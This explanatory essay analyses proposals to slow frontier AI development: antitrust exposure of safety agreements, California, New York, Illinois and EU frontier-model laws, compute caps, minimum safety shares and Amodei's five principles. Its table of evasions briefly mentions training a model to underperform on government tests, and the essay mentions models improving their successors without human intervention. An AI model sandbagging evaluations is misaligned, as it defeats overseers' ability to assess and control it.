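On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They allege that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

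The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same view independently. Altman's reply that OpenAI would "do the same" could look like accepting an offer, but the proposal he was answering was about evaluators and limits no company's output. OpenAI's pauses in training also followed its own security failures. The subscribers will struggle to prove a loss as well, because the companies kept selling their existing products.

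Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A successful plaintiff under US competition law can recover three times the damages, so a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid any meeting that could lead to another lawsuit. That advice would discourage harmless talks about testing methods as well as talks about release dates.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are sensible, but for different measures. A company can hire safety researchers, admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, and developers have shared safety methods for years. Limits on the rate of progress, the second step in Amodei's plan, help a company mainly if its rivals accept them too, and agreeing on them carries most of the legal risk.

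The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to produce and easier to correct, and an exemption might let companies use safety talks as cover for delaying products or dividing up customers. But guidance describes only how officials intend to enforce the law, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

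Protection from private lawsuits generally has to come from Congress. The Defense Production Act already provides a narrow form of it, giving companies a defence under competition law when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. An AI agreement on that model would involve officials from the start, and companies could lose the protection if they discussed prices. It is uncertain whether the existing act could cover a slowdown in AI research, since its main purpose is to increase supply.

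The government's part in the White House Accord gives the companies some practical protection. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce competition law, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that negotiated the December deadlines, so a federal case against the companies for hiring auditors is very unlikely. This protection would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and it would not cover a limit on speed that the companies later added among themselves.

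Employees of frontier companies also addressed the question in an open letter on pacing published in 2026. Staff who speak for themselves do not commit their employers to anything, so such a letter creates less legal risk than a joint statement by chief executives, but it also creates no enforceable duty. Its influence depends on whether the companies fear losing the people who signed. Amodei hopes the same pressure will spread good practices between rivals.

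### Whether companies should set their own rules

Some critics object to voluntary agreements even when they are legal and effective, because the companies with the most to gain write the terms. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. A rule requiring every developer to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows would impose costs only on its rivals.

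A company's interest in the rules it proposes is a fair reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the practices are bad. Any company that adopts a useful safeguard early will benefit when others have to follow, so treating that benefit as evidence of a bad rule would cast suspicion on every proposal except those from companies with poor records.

Karpf is more persuasive about enforcement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic would work alongside people who earn far more. Karpf has seen entry-level jobs there advertised at around $400,000. Many evaluators paid a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff will eventually apply to work there, and the money to pay them the same will probably come from funders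 with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

Two changes would reduce this conflict of interest without a law. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, so that no company chooses its own. Evaluators could also agree not to work for a developer for two years after inspecting it. The Accord includes neither safeguard, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the Accord names no auditors.

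Trump defended self-policing by arguing that AI models are so complex that they are hard for outsiders to examine. The argument has some merit, since the companies employ many of the people who understand the models best. But the external audits in the Accord also depend on outsiders being able to examine the models, and if they can, a public agency could hire some of the same people.

Rules written by the largest developers may also burden smaller ones. In August 2026, before the Accord, the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A $10 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.06% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, but would cost a company that earned $100 million in that period 10% of its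 revenue. A standard could therefore strengthen the largest developers' position even if they designed it in good faith. Duties that depend on a model's capabilities or a company's size would be fairer.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" could reduce the harm. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that this is slightly overstated, because peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably did make reactors safer. But a powerful regulator backed INPO, and no comparable regulator backs the AI developers' agreements.

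## Laws that put the same duties on every large developer

A law can bind unwilling developers, and companies that obey it do not risk a lawsuit for colluding. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most capable models. These laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work, report incidents and, in some cases, let outsiders check what they do.

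### What the laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

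New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can largely reuse the same documents. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

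The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents | January 2026 |
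| New York, RAISE Act | Over $500 million in revenue | The same documents, faster incident reports, supervision by a new office | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

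Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish their reports, whereas the EU requires disclosure to regulators. Publication lets a company read its rivals' reports, which gives it more reason to believe that they are bearing the same costs.

### No minimum for staff, computing power or testing time

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including dangerous abilities, outside testing, security and internal governance, but the developer decides what to do about each. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses writes in *SB 53* (2025) that the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols "rather than dictating safety standards". Neither SB 53 nor New York's matching documents set a minimum number of safety staff, share of computing power or testing period. A developer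 with three safety researchers could comply by publishing an accurate account of their work.

California had considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. Illinois will require them from 2028. An auditor can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but cannot make it hire more researchers unless the framework promises them.

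The EU comes closest to regulating resources. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, so a company that did almost no safety work would probably break the law. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, asks them to give the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. But it does not set a percentage or a headcount, so two companies with very different safety budgets could both comply.

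SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's published safety framework enforceable. If OpenAI had written its 2023 computing pledge into such a framework, California could have fined it for breaking the pledge. Enforcement makes a cautious company's promises more credible, but it also gives every company a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

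### What compliance costs

California's official estimates cover the state's own spending but not developers' spending. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It also quotes the bill's sponsors, who called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors wanted the bill to pass, but their claim is plausible because the leading developers had been publishing similar documents since 2023.

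Suppose a large developer employs 40 people on compliance at $500,000 each and pays $10 million for an annual audit. The $30 million total would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be well below Anthropic's estimated spending on safety computing. Complying with these laws should therefore have little effect on competition between the leading companies.

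The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the law's original version allowed $10 million and $30 million. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine outweighs the savings from a violation only if they are less than $500,000. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

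The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $33 billion, the maximum would be about $1 billion. A fine that grows with the company suits this competition much better than a fixed one, because the gains from breaking the rules also grow.

### A minimum share for safety

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A legislature could turn this appeal into a legal requirement for every large developer.

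Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing into safety in one week of July 2026, so a third would be more than five times that share. Based on its costs for the first half of the year, a third of its research computing would cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion, or 9% to 18% of revenue. By the earlier estimate, a company that made this change alone would fall about three months behind. In Gan's model, if all three developers fell three months behind together, none would become less likely to win the final prize.

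A common minimum also removes an advantage that careless companies have now. Suppose one developer puts 6% of its research computing into safety and another puts in 1%. If both raise their share to a third and computing power grows fourfold a year, the first is delayed by about 90 days and the second by about 104. The 14-day difference is the lead the second developer had gained by putting less into safety.

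The easiest way to evade the rule is to relabel product work as safety work. Suppose a company has 100 units of research computing and uses 6 for alignment and interpretability, 12 for training on people's ratings and 16 for reviewing the activity of its coding agents. If it counts all three as safety work, it can report 34% without changing how it uses its computing. The phrase "ethical use" would make this easier, because it could cover almost anything that makes a chatbot more polite. Honest companies would also struggle with the definition, since much research makes a model both safer and more useful.

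AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the need to define safety research by making companies publish the work. In its proposal, each developer would use a minimum share of its computing power, for example 25%, for safety research, and would have to release the results and most of the code. A company could still use that computing power for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The minimum might start at 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and rise once auditors had learned how to enforce it. Companies could also give the computing power to outside safety organisations.

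Publication is a clever way to deal with relabelling, but it creates other problems. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. A company could also meet the target by publishing large, useless experiments. Auditors would therefore have to judge the quality of the research, even if they no longer had to decide what counts as safety.

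A minimum safety share does not limit how fast developers advance, and in Gan's three-developer model they cancelled part of its benefit by racing faster. AI Futures Project would prevent this by reserving another 70% of computing power for customers, which leaves 5% for capability research.

Some proposals would take effect only after a trigger. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests requiring companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety once models reach a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. This is a weak basis for an AI budget because reactors and language models fail in very different ways. Companies may accept a future requirement more readily than an immediate one, but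 a trigger also gives them a reason to make their models look less capable than they are.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic supported the three state laws, but in June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety procedures was no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models more like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block releases. His November essay extends this to models that a company uses only internally. It sets out five principles for a law that, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table lists the principles and one way a company might evade each.

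| Principle | Duty on every frontier developer | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model starts, and disclose serious incidents | Base a reassuring assessment on a few easy tests |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or a licensed organisation, with officials able to block them | Train a model to underperform on the tests |
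| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Make sensitive decisions in meetings that the evaluators do not attend |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Present each model as only slightly better than the last |
| Pacing | Hold back training or release at set capability levels until safety and security catch up | Dispute whether a model has reached the level |

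The first three principles would mainly raise the standard at the companies that do the least, since Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators. None of the five sets a minimum safety budget, but a company might need a larger safety team to pass the tests, particularly if the government could stop it from using a model that failed.

The waiting period does the most to equalise the burden of delay. Lifland quotes Amodei's argument that it would separate ordinary use of AI in research from models that build their own successors without human intervention. A developer that waited alone would fall behind, but if its rivals also had to wait, its chance of winning Gan's prize would not change. The burden would not be exactly equal, because a company that relies heavily on its newest model for research would lose more than one whose researchers still do most of the work.

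The rule depends on what counts as a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the law ignored improvements of less than 10% on some agreed measure. A company could then almost double its score through eight improvements of 9% each without ever having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had completed its wait, instead of with the one just before it.

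The exception for safety work creates another loophole. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait sensibly lets staff use the new model for safety and security research at once, since they need to study it. But if a safety project produces useful training data during the wait, the company could later use that data to make its next model more capable. An embedded evaluator would have to track a project's results as well as its official purpose.

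Officials would have to use their judgement to apply the second and fifth principles, and they could do so unevenly. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. AI Futures Project argues that officials would find it harder to use limits on computing power to punish a company they dislike, because the same percentage applies to every company.

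### Caps on computing power for capability research

Dean and Larsen propose that, from January 2027, each developer use at most 15% of its computing power for capability research and move the rest to customers, safeguards and safety research. In their illustration, a typical developer before the change uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research.

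They estimate that the cap would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. The simple formula used earlier for Anthropic gives a similar result. If computing power grows fourfold a year, cutting the share from 64% to 15% costs

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.05 years.

After that time, 15% of the larger total equals the 64% of the smaller total that the company used before. The cap therefore only delays progress, and Dean and Larsen want governments to use the extra year to prepare more lasting rules.

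The cap would require the largest cuts from the companies that put the most computing power into capability research. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing power, and one puts 64 into capability research while the other puts in 30. Under the cap, each would have 15 for that research. Both could earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers, so the cap would be easier on them than an order to leave the chips idle.

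Companies would be tempted to meet a minimum for safety by labeling product work as safety, and to evade a cap on capability research by labeling that research as something else. Dean and Larsen consider such mislabeling one of the two most worrying loopholes. The other is research on chips that the company does not report, such as experiments run by a partner. AI Futures Project raises a related problem with computing power reserved for customers. A friendly customer could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The group would ban developers from buying such data or training on what their customers do.

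Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address relabelling with a deliberately broad definition. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, though they leave out activities that use very little computing power. This would make evasion harder, but it could also discourage some of the most attractive safety research. An alignment method that makes a model both more honest and more useful would count towards the cap and compete for chips with projects that do nothing for safety.

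Enforcement depends on records of computing power even if the law limits something else. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A company could evade a waiting period the same way. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first include computing records in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them into financial reports or another document with stronger penalties for false statements.

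*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), favours combining a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research. Lifland thinks a cap is more promising than Amodei's fifth principle, which would require regulators to judge whether safety had kept up with capability.

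OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another common limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor them better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but note that companies could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly, so it would appear to be well within the limit.

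### Small developers and incumbents

California and New York exempt smaller companies from the main duties, which spares start-ups the fixed costs of compliance, but a company that crosses the threshold takes on the full cost at once. The $30 million in the earlier example would be about 6% of revenue for a developer with revenue just above $500 million. Percentage rules avoid this jump because the cost grows with the company.

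Exempting smaller developers also leaves a gap in safety. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, which could require further legislation. A threshold based on the number of training operations becomes less reliable as methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

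Like Karpf, the technology blogger Rod Trent thinks that the leading companies' proposals serve their own interests. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's first pacing essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Anthropic supported SB 53, while several business groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to the California Assembly. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the RAISE Act.

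This suspicion is hard to support for the existing laws, which exempt small developers from most duties and cost large ones very little. It is more serious for a cap on capability research. Suppose a leader has 200 units of computing power and a challenger has 100. Without a cap, the challenger can match the leader's research by using 80% of its chips while the leader uses 40%. Under a 15% cap, the leader would have 30 units for research and the challenger 15, and the challenger could not close the gap by devoting a larger share of its chips to research.

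Like Amodei's principles, a cap that applied only to companies at the frontier would let challengers catch up. But a company just behind the frontier could race without limits until it reached the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by imposing the cap shortly before a company reached the frontier, but they would need to measure capabilities accurately.

### Rivals in China

An American law would not restrict Chinese developers. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, or about a year if American companies stopped, because China would have less to copy. The delay from a 60- to 90-day wait fits within that year, but the 15% cap could use up most of it.

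Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' lead over China in months matters less than its lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. If American developers used 15% of their computing power for capability research and Chinese developers used 64% of theirs, the Americans would still be using about twice as much (1.35 units to 0.64, where China's total is one unit).

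The comparison looks worse for the United States if China can pool its computing power and American companies cannot, an objection Parrack also considers. Five equal American companies would have 0.27 units each, less than half as much as a combined Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls still keeping advanced chips out of China. It therefore gives good reason to think America could withstand a short, moderate slowdown, but weaker reason to think it could withstand an indefinite cap.

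Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably need an international agreement, though Trump has ruled out working with China. The EU's AI Act already covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. But a Chinese developer can avoid those duties by not selling there, and the Act would not slow its research at home.

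### Federal law and stricter states

Congress could also pass a federal law that overrides state laws. A single national standard would save companies from following different rules in each state. A weak standard would equalise compliance costs as well as a strong one, but if it blocked stricter state laws, careful developers who did more than it required would have the same disadvantage they have now.

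Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz reports that he also opposes using federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits over harms they negligently cause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and only on the safety matters those rules covered.

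OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would also override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal describes this override in much more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the danger thresholds or the organisations that would assess companies. If Congress adopted the more detailed parts first, developers could be freed from state laws years before anyone was ready to enforce the federal duties meant to replace them.

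Existing state laws can reduce duplication without a federal override. California can accept a federal incident reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and Davis Polk describes a similar provision in New York. The states have also limited the burden by copying each other's requirements.

State laws are less suited to controlling the pace of research. A developer can easily publish a report for California, but if California alone imposed a 90-day wait, the company might move its research to Texas, as factories moved between New York counties with different pollution rules. A waiting period or a cap would therefore probably have to be federal. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both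 houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto a bill.
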